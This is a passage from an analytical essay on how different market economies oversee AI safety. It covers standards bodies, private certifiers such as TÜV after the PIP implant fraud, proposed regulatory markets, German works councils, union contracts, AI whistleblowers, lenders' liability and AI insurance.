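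The standardisers are right that somebody has to do that engineering work, because any regulator would struggle without it. But the right to comment on a draft is of little use to a campaign group that cannot pay someone to read its hundreds of pages. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry in November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), and two days later announced that she had asked the Commission for more transparency. It might be better for the legislature or a public authority to choose the measure of fairness and the limit, and for the committee to specify how to test for it. The AI Act mostly leaves those choices open, so they fall to the committee, or to each company if the standard only requires it to choose a measure and write down its reasons.

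### The German testers and the breast implant scandal

Germany's best-known private testers, the TÜV organisations, grew out of associations of factory owners. The first began in Mannheim in 1866, after a boiler exploded at a brewery. Its members paid engineers to inspect their boilers, and German states gradually accepted these inspections in place of their own. The owners had a shared reason to coordinate in the way Hall and Soskice describe, since an explosion at one factory could kill people next door and bring stricter regulation for every owner. Today the TÜV organisations are large companies that compete for customers worldwide. Several are notified bodies under EU product laws, and they also inspect cars.

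A manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body that certifies it, and can pick one in any EU country. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, chose TÜV Rheinland. From around 2001, PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland audited the company's quality system for years and kept certifying it. The auditors announced their visits, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone beforehand. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures. By then, about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

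TÜV Rheinland said that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, although they had to act if they saw signs that a device might not comply. PIP's purchase records would have shown that it was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. The EU has since tightened its medical device rules, and notified bodies must now make unannounced visits at least once every five years and test samples.

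TÜV Rheinland's reputation and its roots in German industry did not prevent this. The original boiler inspectors worked for neighbours who would suffer from one another's accidents, whereas PIP was a customer in another country, and the women who bore the risk belonged to no such group. The American Food and Drug Administration, a public authority, had visited PIP's factory in 2000 and warned the company about how it made its saline implants. One case does not show that public inspectors are generally better, especially as French officials also took years to find the fraud.

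The case matters for AI because EN 18286 is also a quality management standard. An auditor can confirm that a developer has procedures for testing its hiring software and records of following them, even if the software on sale differs from the version in the records. Software is also easier to change than silicone. The AI Act lets notified bodies run additional tests, and an auditor who has seen only the paperwork should probably use that power.

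### A market in private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a design that looks well suited to a liberal market economy. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate. Governments, they argue, lack the technical ability to write detailed rules for AI, while leaving the rules to industry standards bodies takes choices about values away from elected officials. Their answer is to split the work:

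1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI may approve.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence and must show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Companies have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government audits the regulators and can act against those that fail.

A private regulator, unlike a notified body, would devise its own rules and tools. One overseeing banks, for example, might require automatic access to samples of their transactions and use AI to look for problems. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better tools than a public agency would build, and think the same regulator could operate in many countries if each licensed it.

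The obvious danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator, as PIP might have wished to. A rough calculation shows what the government has to do about it. Suppose going easy on clients brings a private regulator extra profit g, the government discovers this with probability a, and the regulator then loses a licence worth L. Leniency does not pay if

a·L ≥ g.

Suppose a licence is worth 50 to a regulator, which can gain 5 by being lenient. The government then has to catch only one lenient regulator in ten. If more regulators enter the market, each licence is worth less, and the gain from leniency rises because clients can switch more easily. With a licence worth 15 and a gain of 9, the government must catch six in ten. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a competitive market in regulators may need a more capable state than a monopoly would.

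Auditing also depends on outcomes that the government can count. A bank's AI approves or rejects thousands of payments a day, so the government would soon notice if a private regulator was doing a bad job. But the worst outcomes of frontier AI are rare. If one regulator's clients have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another's have a 2 per cent chance, the first has about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record after ten years and the second about 82 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence of which regulator was better. The government would have to judge their methods directly, which requires the technical knowledge that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model will not work in all circumstances, and it seems much better to try it on everyday AI.

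Under SB 813, a 2025 California bill, the state's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models. Developers with a certificate would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injuries. Supporters of such bodies now usually call them independent verification organisations. The bill did not become law that year.

The United States already has a modest precedent in OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, which recognises about 20 private laboratories that compete to certify electrical and other equipment for use at work. They include UL and the American subsidiaries of two TÜV companies. These laboratories test against existing standards, whereas Hadfield and Clark's regulators would write their own rules. Still, both Germany and the United States let manufacturers choose among private testers under public supervision, and sometimes the same company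 does the testing in both countries.

### NIST and CAISI

The American government also has a public standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which does measurement work and advises on standards but is not a regulator. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework describes how an organisation can identify, measure and manage risks. Companies use it voluntarily, and following it gives them no general presumption of compliance, unlike following a harmonised standard in Europe. But some states have attached legal benefits to it. The AI law that took effect in Texas in January 2026 offers a defence to companies that substantially follow a NIST framework and discover a violation themselves, so the standard takes effect through the courts, much as one would expect in the United States.

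NIST also makes up for some of the fragmentation under ANSI. In 2025 it began writing "zero drafts", early texts on subjects such as model documentation, for private standards bodies to develop. These drafts give the competing organisations a common starting point without giving any of them DIN's privileged position.

For frontier models, the most relevant part of NIST is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department created in June 2025 by renaming and redirecting its AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. CAISI tests models itself, and in September 2025 it reported that AI agents running on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on the American models it tested.

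The EU has requested AI standards for high-risk systems, but its rules for frontier models rely on the Code of Practice. That is probably sensible, because if a committee needs three years to agree on a test, developers will have long since replaced the models it was written for. A public laboratory such as CAISI can design a new test in weeks. But the test produces a measurement, such as the factor of 12, and someone with legal authority still has to decide what number is too high to allow a release.

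## Works councils and unions

The people who work with an AI system see it every day, while an outside tester may examine it for only a few days. Workers notice when a warehouse robot moves unpredictably, or when a scheduling program keeps giving the same people the night shift. The response depends on whether they can complain without risking their jobs and whether managers have to listen. In Germany, an elected works council can delay or change many AI systems before the employer switches them on. Few workplaces in liberal market economies have anything similar, and most private-sector employees in Germany don't have a council either.

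### What a German works council can do

German works councils get their powers from the Works Constitution Act. Employees of a private establishment with at least five permanent staff may elect a council but don't have to. The council represents both union members and non-members, and it may not call a strike. Its rights over AI vary considerably in strength, and parliament spelled out some of them in 2021.

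| Right | When it applies to AI | What the council can do |
|---|---|---|
| Information (section 80) | The council needs the information for its duties | See documents and question staff who know the system |
| Outside expert (section 80, extended in 2021) | The council has to assess the introduction or use of AI | Call in an adviser |
| Consultation (section 90, extended in 2021) | The employer plans work processes that use AI | Comment while the plans can still change, but not block them |
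| Approval of criteria (sections 94 and 95, the latter extended in 2021) | The employer sets general criteria for assessing or selecting staff, even if AI draws up the selection guidelines | Refuse approval |
| Joint decision (section 87) | The technology can monitor staff, or the employer must choose how to meet a duty to protect their health | Refuse agreement |

If the council refuses under either of the last two rights, a conciliation committee can settle the matter, and its decision is binding.

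The right to a joint decision on monitoring, section 87(1) no. 6, is the most useful of these for AI because the courts read it broadly. The text covers devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance, but the Federal Labour Court has long held that a device only has to be suitable for monitoring, as Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* explains. The law firm network Ius Laboris estimates that 80 per cent of IT applications can reveal something about users' performance or behaviour. The right therefore covers many AI tools not bought for surveillance, such as a program that helps call-centre staff write replies and records how long each reply took. The court treats it as a right of defence, so a council can use it to resist or reshape a system that the employer wants, but not to demand one.

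However, a system's ability to monitor staff is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In January 2024 a works council asked the Hamburg labour court to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts. The court refused, partly because the employer could not see the data in those accounts and so could not use it to monitor anyone. A council may therefore have a stronger right over a harmless program that logs keystrokes than over a chatbot whose mistakes could hurt customers.

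### A ranking tool, from proposal to agreement

Suppose a wholesaler wants software that ranks its 400 warehouse employees every week by speed and errors, and recommends some of them for promotion. The proposal would go through five steps:

1. The company tells the council about the plan early enough for objections to influence it, and hands over the documents the council asks for.
2. The council brings in an expert on AI. Since 2021 the company can no longer argue that an expert is unnecessary, but the two sides still have to agree on details such as the fee, which the company pays. The expert must keep the company's trade secrets.
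3. They negotiate. The council might accept rankings of teams but not of individuals, or insist that a manager review every promotion and that the company delete scores after three months. It might also ask for a check on whether older employees score badly because they get the heaviest orders.
4. If they agree, they sign a works agreement, which binds the company directly. Either side can normally end it at three months' notice, but on matters of joint decision its terms continue to apply until a new agreement replaces them.
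5. If they cannot agree, either side can call in the conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. With three members a side, the first vote might be 3–3. The committee then discusses the matter again and the chair joins the second vote. The losing side has two weeks to ask the labour court to find that the committee exceeded its powers.

The company may not use the software until the works council agrees or the committee decides. Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*, written for foreign investors, states that the employer can act on matters of joint decision only if the works council agrees.

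Much of the council's bargaining power comes from delay. Suppose, as an invented example, that software would save a company 20,000 euros a month and conciliation would take five months. Going to the conciliation committee would lose the company 100,000 euros even if it won on every point, so it does better to accept any safeguards that cost less than that. Covington (2026) warns companies that works council rights may significantly affect the timetable of AI projects. Delay costs the company the same whether the council's objection is good or bad. Luther, another law firm, complains that the courts' interpretation is too rigid and leads some councils to obstruct software just to use their rights. The incentive these firms describe is real, although both advise employers, who see the expensive cases.

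Austrian councils have an even stronger right. According to Eurofound's *Austria* (2023), systems for controlling employees that affect human dignity are unlawful without a works agreement. An arbitrator cannot replace the council's consent, and if a workplace has no council, the employer needs each employee's consent.

### Evidence from workplace safety

Political scientist Steven Kelman compared Swedish and American workplace safety regulation in *Regulating America, Regulating Sweden* (1981), drawing on the rules themselves and interviews with officials and inspectors. The Swedish agency negotiated its rules with unions and employers, while the American agency, OSHA, held formal hearings and then often had to defend its rules in court. The two countries' rules were still about equally strict. Kelman attributed this largely to the officials in both agencies, who believed in protecting workers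 and usually chose the more protective option.

Enforcement differed more. American inspectors fined firms for violations they found on a first visit, while Swedish inspectors mostly gave advice and warnings. Kelman found no sign that Swedish firms complied less as a result. Swedish inspectors also had help from employees' safety stewards, who could halt dangerous work until an inspector arrived. The comparison covers only two countries in the 1970s, but it is good evidence that regulators who bargain with industry can still write strict rules. It also suggests that the type of economy affects how a country makes and enforces safety rules more than how strict the rules are.

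Worker representation can also make workplaces safer in a liberal economy. In *Coal Mine Safety* (2013), the legal scholar Alison Morantz studied American underground coal mines using data from 1993 to 2010. After adjusting for other differences between mines, she found that unionised mines had 14 to 32 per cent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 per cent fewer deaths, depending on the method. But unionised mines reported less serious injuries more often, perhaps because miners with a union felt freer to do so. Judging employers by their number of AI incident reports could therefore penalise those whose staff speak up.

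### Do works councils hold back technology?

Representatives who can delay a system may also discourage employers from buying it. In 2019 Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes tested this using the IAB Establishment Panel, a large annual survey of German employers, linked to data on employees and occupations. On average, establishments with a works council had less digital technology than comparable ones without. But where many employees did physically demanding work, works councils were associated with more digital technology.

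Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini found a more positive relationship in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (2023). In a survey of more than 20,000 establishments in 28 European countries, those with employee representation were more likely to use robots and data-analysis software. The robot finding fits the German result if robots take over heavy work that employees are glad to lose. Neither study was an experiment. Well-run firms may be more likely to have both a council and modern equipment, and statistical controls can only partly correct for that.

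In October 2026, the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Mitbestimmte Unternehmen sind bei Digitalisierung erfolgreicher* reported that companies with co-determination, the German term for employees' share in decisions, were more successful at digitalisation. The foundation belongs to the DGB, Germany's trade union confederation, and in announcing the finding it also warned that a planned European company form, "EU Inc.", would threaten co-determination. The foundation therefore has an interest in the result. The result may still be right, but the academic studies deserve more weight, and their findings differ.

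None of this work measures whether AI systems became safer. The closest evidence on how employers use AI comes from Virginia Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady, who compared call centres in German and Norwegian telecommunications companies in 2023. Software there can record and score almost everything an employee does. Worker representatives in both countries used their rights to take part in decisions, together with data protection law, to negotiate limits on how managers could use data about individuals. The researchers chose cases with strong representation to show what it can achieve, so their findings are weak evidence about the average call centre.

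### Who has no council?

Most German workplaces have no works council. *Tarifbindung und betriebliche Interessenvertretung* (Hohendanner and Kohaut, 2025) reports that, in the 2024 wave of the same employer survey, only 7 per cent of private establishments with at least five staff had one. These were mostly large establishments, so they employed 37 per cent of the staff, down from 49 per cent in 1996.

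| Part of the German economy, 2024 | Employees with a works council or public-sector staff council |
|---|---|
| Establishments with 5 to 9 employees | 2% |
| Establishments with 21 to 50 employees | 16% |
| Establishments with more than 200 employees | 84% |
| Capital and durable goods industry | 70% |
| Information and communication | 39% |
| Retail | 17% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 9% |

The figures by industry leave out establishments with fewer than five employees. They suggest that joint decision-making on AI is realistic in a large engineering company but unlikely in a small software firm or a restaurant chain that schedules its waiters by algorithm.

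A works council may be unable to judge an AI system. Detlef Gerst of the metalworkers' union IG Metall, drawing on research by Martin Krzywdzinski, reports that councils seldom have enough time or information, and that these gaps are larger in smaller workplaces. His union has an interest in stronger rights, but here he is admitting a weakness on its own side. An expert helps with a single project, but suppliers may update software every few weeks, and a council that approved one version has no simple way to tell whether the next behaves differently.

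The employer may not know much more than the works council about how an AI tool works. Among German establishments that use generative AI, 90 per cent use generally available tools and only 6 per cent develop their own models, according to the Institute for Employment Research, IAB (2026). A council can bargain with its employer over the use of a ranking tool, but has no rights against the company that trained the model. Even within one business, the local council may be the wrong one to negotiate. When a shop's council tried to ban a headset system, the Federal Labour Court held that it was not responsible for a system used across several sites, according to SHRM, an American association of personnel managers.

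Many councils are therefore negotiating separately over the same few products. In *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026), Ernesto Klengel, who directs the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's institute for labour law, argues that they are doing their best to reduce the risks to staff but that standards above the level of the firm will be indispensable in the medium term. His argument is persuasive, because a supplier that ignores one council's questions could hardly ignore a test that every customer required.

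Several organisations offer templates and guidance. HUMAINE, a publicly funded research centre in Bochum, has an annotated model agreement, *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026), and Bitkom, the digital industry's association, has a guide, *KI und Mitbestimmung* (2026). The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus* proposes checklists and a moderated discussion of what a system should do, and distinguishes technology that assists employees from technology to which they delegate tasks. Works councils can use these instead of starting from scratch, but suppliers are not required to follow them.

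Councils also have little role in preventing harm to the public. The Act gives them duties concerning the staff and, as an exception, environmental protection in the establishment. A council could challenge hiring software through its right to approve selection guidelines, but it has no comparable right over a bank's lending model that treats customers unfairly, and customers do not elect it. If council members learned that a developer's model could help someone build a weapon, and the employer had declared the finding confidential, the Act's secrecy rule would normally stop them from publishing it. This case is largely hypothetical, because most frontier developers are American companies without works councils.

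### The German dispute over AI and co-determination

In February 2026 the union confederation called for new, clear rules on AI, including on co-determination, while acknowledging that reliable studies of AI's effects on employees and workplaces were rare (DGB, *KI in der Arbeitswelt*, 2026). In September employers sought to limit and speed up works councils' involvement in certain cases, to give themselves more freedom in crises and restructurings (dpa-AFX, *Arbeitgeber*, 2026). IG Metall opposed any cut in councils' rights (dpa-AFX, *IG Metall*, 2026).

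Some cooperation continued. In November the research institute Fraunhofer IAO and the service workers' union ver.di published ten shared principles for designing work with AI (*Gute Arbeit mit KI*, 2026). In December the DGB and the employers' confederation, the BDA, agreed on a position on the economic opportunities of AI but not on the role of co-determination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

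This is awkward for the theory of two types of market economy. The associations met, exchanged views and produced a joint paper, as it predicts, but they did not settle who decides, which is the most important question for safety. In the theory, German employers also benefit from institutions that secure them skilled and cooperative staff, so their wish to curb councils in some cases implies that they think the disadvantages outweigh the benefits there. If parliament sided with them, Germany could still have strong associations but offer employees less protection from a badly designed AI system.

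### Union contracts in liberal economies

American law makes it hard for even a willing company to set up a works council. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 bars employers from dominating or supporting labour organisations, because companies had used staff committees they controlled to keep unions out. When Volkswagen wanted a German-style council at its plant in Chattanooga, Tennessee, the usual legal view was that the workers would first need a union. They voted against unionising in 2014, by 712 to 626, and the plant got no council, though they voted for a union in 2024.

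Employees therefore depend mainly on union contracts. The best-known contract covering AI is the three-year agreement that Hollywood's film and television writers won in 2023 after a 148-day strike. Under it, studios could not treat AI output as a writer's work or as source material, which protected writers' credits and pay. Studios also could not require writers to use AI, and they had to disclose when material they gave writers came from AI. Writers could choose to use AI with the studio's consent.

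Later contracts are similar. One for dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts, which runs until 2030, bans fully automated equipment. Video game performers struck for almost a year before a 2025 contract required their consent for digital replicas of their voices and movements. These terms are stricter than many German works agreements, and they show that workers in a liberal economy can negotiate precise limits on AI. But the writers and performers needed long strikes to win theirs, whereas German works councils have a statutory right to negotiations.

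The bigger difference is in how many employees collective agreements cover. Only about 6 per cent of American private-sector employees belonged to a union in 2024, and union contracts covered few non-members. Bach (2026) reports in *Tarifbindung statt Geltung stärken* that only 15 per cent of German employees are union members, but collective agreements apply to almost half, because coverage depends more on whether the employer accepts an agreement than on whether the employee joins a union.

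British rules are again closer to Europe's than American rules are. Since the 1970s, unions that an employer recognises have been able to appoint safety representatives, who may inspect the workplace. The employer must now also consult them on the health and safety consequences of new technology. A representative in a warehouse could use this right to question a robot's speed but could not veto the robot, and many workplaces have no recognised union.

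The EU's AI Act will give employees a weaker right that does not depend on national institutions. Employers will have to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. *AI regulation in the EU and the world of work* (Moore, Petrucci and Muldoon, 2025) acknowledges that this is important but argues that the Act as a whole overwhelmingly favours business. In a German company with a works council, the duty adds little to what the Works Constitution Act already requires. In Ireland, a liberal economy without compulsory works councils, employees may learn about systems they would otherwise never have heard of, but the duty gives them no way to stop one.

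### Letters and whistleblowers at AI companies

Researchers at frontier developers also have power because rivals would gladly hire them. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to design AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, and was free to do so because it had made the promise unilaterally. A German employer that wanted to abandon a works agreement on a matter it must decide jointly with its works council would have to negotiate a new one or go to conciliation.

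Employees do not always use this power to promote caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within days. Many employees owned a stake in the company and would soon have been able to sell shares, so the dismissal threatened their own money as well as their employer. Few works councils could exert as much pressure, and here it weakened the board that was supposed to supervise the company.

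In July 2026, more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies used a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter was about danger to everyone, which a works council has hardly any power to address. Neither the companies nor the government had any duty to reply. The heads of several leading developers spoke in favour of slowing down that September, but nobody has shown that the letter persuaded them.

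A whistleblower who reveals a particular fact, such as a failed test that the company has concealed, takes more personal risk than someone who signs a letter expressing a general worry. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the practice. In June that year, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

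Legislators have since closed part of this gap. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act, both in liberal economies such as Ireland and in coordinated ones such as Germany. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep the person who used it informed. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices the danger while training the model may have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

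## Banks, shareholders and insurers as monitors of safety

A bank or insurer that worries about a company's safety can charge it more or refuse its business, whereas employees who report a danger may lose their jobs. The theory of two types of market economy implies that German finance should use this power more than American finance, but the evidence gives this little support. In theory, a German bank with a long-term stake in a manufacturer, and inside knowledge of it, would want the company to avoid rare disasters, while dispersed American shareholders, who see only published figures, would prefer higher profits now. However, German banks have sold much of their shareholding in industrial companies, lenders everywhere care mainly about repayment, and the clearest case of lenders making firms safer comes from the United States.

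### What a lender has to lose

Hall and Soskice describe networks that gave German investors inside information. A bank could also have learned of a danger early through these networks, though Hall and Soskice did not write about safety. Share options made up a smaller part of managers' pay in Germany than in liberal market economies, so German managers had less to gain from raising the current year's profit.

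Suppose a robot manufacturer is worth 100 million euros, of which a bank has lent 60 million and shareholders own the rest. Each year, its AI software has a 2 per cent chance of causing an accident that destroys the company and does 200 million euros of harm to other people, who receive no compensation. A better test of the software would remove the risk.

| Who loses | Loss in an accident (million euros) | Average loss per year (million euros) |
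|---|---|---|
| Bank | 60 | 1.2 |
| Shareholders | 40 | 0.8 |
| Everyone else | 200 | 4.0 |

If the test costs 1 million euros a year, the shareholders are better off if the company skips it. But a bank that knows about the danger will charge at least 1.2 million euros more in interest unless the company runs the test, so the company runs it. A bank without inside information would not know to ask for the test.

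If the test costs 3 million euros a year, it is still worthwhile for society, because it prevents average losses of 6 million. But the company would rather pay the extra interest and keep the risk. And if the bank's loan is secured on a factory that would survive the accident, the bank has little reason to ask about the software.

Patient owners with inside access can also fail to prevent wrongdoing. In 2015 the Porsche and Piëch families and the state of Lower Saxony together controlled more than 70 per cent of the votes in Volkswagen, and employee representatives held half the seats on its supervisory board. American regulators, not these insiders, exposed the software that Volkswagen used to cheat on diesel emissions tests.

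German banks also have less inside access than they once did. Deutsche Bank owned about a quarter of the car maker Daimler-Benz in the mid-1990s, but less than 5 per cent of its successor, DaimlerChrysler, by the end of 2005. From 2002, the government encouraged companies to sell such stakes by exempting them from nearly all tax on the gains. Many smaller German firms still borrow from a local savings or cooperative bank that has known them for decades. That bank may judge a firm's order book well, but it probably can't tell whether a robot's vision system fails in poor light.

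### Does bank finance make industry cleaner?

No study appears to have tested whether bank-financed firms build safer AI. The nearest large test is De Haas and Popov's *Finance and Green Growth* (2023), which covers carbon dioxide emissions from 16 industries in 48 countries between 1990 and 2015. Carbon-intensive industries reduced their emissions faster where the stock market was larger relative to bank and other credit, which is the opposite of what the simple argument for banks implies.

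The main reason was that stock markets helped these industries to develop cleaner technology. A 2021 draft by De Haas and Popov discusses why banks might be worse at this. A lender cannot easily seize and resell a half-finished invention, and a new technology may reduce the value of the older equipment that secures its existing loans. Banks may also look ahead only to the repayment date, which would make them less patient lenders than the theory suggests.

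The draft estimated that emissions per head would fall by about 23 per cent if every country that relied less on shares than on credit moved to an equal split. That estimate is doubtful because it rests on comparisons between whole countries, the weakest part of the analysis. Listo, Saberian and Thivierge (2023), in *Finance and green growth*, reran the published analysis and found coding errors. After they corrected these, the country-level link was at best significant at the 10 per cent level, and one set of estimates shrank by a factor of two to four. The main industry-level results held. De Haas and Popov (2023), in *A reply to Listo, Saberian and Thivierge*, acknowledged a coding mistake but argued that their findings held, though the effects were smaller. They published a formal correction in 2025.

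Even the corrected result is only an indirect test of the theory. It measures how much firms borrow, not whether their banks own shares in them or know what happens inside them. The measure also doesn't separate liberal from coordinated economies as the theory does, since Australia and Canada, which are liberal, had roughly the same split between shares and credit as Finland and the Netherlands, which are coordinated. Carbon dioxide is also much easier to measure than the risk of a rare accident that nobody has yet seen.

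The draft also cites Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster's finding that privately held American firms emitted less greenhouse gas than otherwise similar publicly traded ones. This supports half of the original argument, since it suggests that dispersed shareholders may be poor monitors, even though bank lenders are no better. Perhaps the best monitor is a large shareholder, who gains from innovation and has a reason to find out what the company is doing.

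### When American law made lenders pay

Lenders will care more about harm to outsiders if the law makes them pay for it. The United States did this with polluted land, partly unintentionally. Fleet Factors, a finance company, had lent money to a cloth-printing works in Georgia, with the factory as security. The works closed in 1981, and Fleet arranged an auction of some of the equipment. In 1984 the EPA found 700 drums of toxic chemicals and 44 truckloads of material containing asbestos there. It spent nearly $400,000 dealing with them and sued Fleet for the cost.

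The federal law on toxic sites, known as Superfund, exempts lenders that hold property only as security and do not take part in managing it. In *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp* (1990), the Eleventh Circuit read this exemption narrowly. Under its reading, a lender could be liable if it was involved enough in a borrower's finances that it could have influenced the handling of waste, even if it never tried to. Critics warned that lenders would avoid borrowers that handled toxic waste or stay out of their affairs. The judges thought lenders would instead inspect a borrower's waste systems, charge more where these were poor, and insist on improvements.

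The ruling alarmed banks, and the law firm Riker Danzig, in *Federal environmental law amended to codify lender protections*, describes a "chilling effect" on lending. The EPA narrowed lenders' liability by regulation in 1992, but a court struck the regulation down in 1994. Congress wrote much of the regulation into law in 1996, as Buzbee (1996) explains in *CERCLA's New Safe Harbors for Banks, Lenders, and Fiduciaries*. Since then, a lender has generally been liable only if it actually takes part in decisions about hazardous substances.

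This reversal let researchers test the judges' prediction. Using Census Bureau data on individual firms, Bellon (2021), in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, found that once lenders had less to fear, their borrowers polluted more on site, invested less in pollution control and committed 17.54 per cent more environmental violations. The effects were larger for firms close to bankruptcy or with high environmental risks. Employment rose slightly, so the stricter rule probably had some economic cost.

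Bellon's result is good evidence that lenders can make firms safer, and it comes from a liberal market economy without German-style ties between banks and industry. It suggests that legal responsibility matters more than the type of economy. However, no inspection of an AI model is nearly as conclusive as sending an engineer to look for leaking drums. A similar law for AI might also push developers to raise money from shareholders instead of lenders, and shareholders normally lose no more than they invested.

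### Insurers that inspect

Germany's *Berufsgenossenschaften*, accident insurance associations that date from a law of 1884, are much stronger monitors of safety than its banks. Nine now cover private business, each responsible for particular industries. Employers must belong and pay all the contributions, and the association pays for treatment, rehabilitation and pensions after accidents at work. In return, an injured employee normally cannot sue the employer.

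These associations also write safety rules, which become binding once the Federal Ministry of Labour approves them. Their inspectors can enter workplaces, order changes and impose fines. Contributions depend on how dangerous the industry is and partly on each company's own accident record, so a manufacturer whose robots keep injuring people will pay more. Employers and employees have equal numbers of seats on the governing bodies. The theory expects this kind of co-regulation in a coordinated economy. Unlike a bank, the association has to pay for the harm.

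The associations could do a great deal to make AI-guided machines safer, because they receive accident reports from every company in an industry and can change a rule for all of them. But they cover only injuries and illnesses at work, so they do not pay when hiring software turns down a qualified applicant or a bank's model unfairly refuses a loan. They also have no power over the developer of a general-purpose model.

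American insurers have long carried out inspections too. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began insuring and inspecting boilers in Connecticut in 1866, the same year that factory owners in Mannheim founded their inspection association. Nearly all American states also make employers insure against workplace injuries, mostly with private companies that charge more to employers with bad records. The main difference is that a private insurer can't make rules for a whole industry. It can require sprinklers as a condition of its policy, but a customer that objects may find another insurer that doesn't.

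### AI insurance since 2025

Private insurers began to withdraw coverage for AI risks as companies were adopting AI widely. Most business liability policies did not mention AI, so companies generally assumed that it was covered. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warned that insurers were preparing to exclude some or all uses of AI at renewal. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for almost any use of AI.

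At the same time, new firms began to sell insurance specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla started offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI system it has assessed performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. This comes close to what CSIS hopes for, which is that firms will adopt better safety practices to get lower premiums and that those practices will gradually become the industry's standard. So far, though, these policies cover businesses with fairly ordinary risks.

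Frontier developers have found it much harder to buy enough cover. According to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. The higher figure is a fifth of the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a single copyright case. As EconoFact explains, insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents, and some developers have considered setting aside investors' money to cover claims themselves.

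Insurers especially fear a single mistake that causes thousands of claims. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million because of an AI failure. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and hardly ever more than 130, so $130 million is nearly always enough to pay them. If all the customers use the same model and a single flaw would affect them all, losses still average $100 million a year, but the insurer has no claims in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other.

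Inspecting each customer would do little to prevent that loss, because the flaw is in the model and only the developer can fix it. An insurer could inspect the developer instead, but it would have no financial reason to prevent damage above the policy limit. An insurer that provides $300 million of cover loses the same amount whether an accident does $1 billion of damage or $1 trillion. In both types of economy, insurers are promising monitors of everyday AI but weak monitors of the worst risks of frontier AI.

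### The investors behind frontier AI

Banks of the kind the theory describes provide very little of frontier AI's funding. Technology companies and venture funds paid for much of the early growth, and developers have since turned to the bond and stock markets as well.

The ties between some technology companies resemble the old German network of shareholders, suppliers and customers. Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025, sold it computing power, and built OpenAI's models into its own products. But when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft learned of it only shortly before the public did, and then offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow. Its interest was in keeping its supplier's work going. Microsoft later took a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board, but gave it up in July 2024 while competition authorities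 were examining the relationship. Competition law can therefore discourage the close ties that would let one company monitor another.

Venture funds know the companies they invest in, but they expect most to fail and depend on a few very large successes. A fund may therefore accept a small chance of ruining a developer for a better chance that it leads the market. Bondholders don't share in those gains, but they may have even less reason to study a model's safety. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, and its advertising business can probably repay them whatever happens to its AI models. A lender whose loan is secured by a data centre also has little reason to study safety, because the building and its chips would still be valuable to another developer after an accident.

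### What Anthropic told investors

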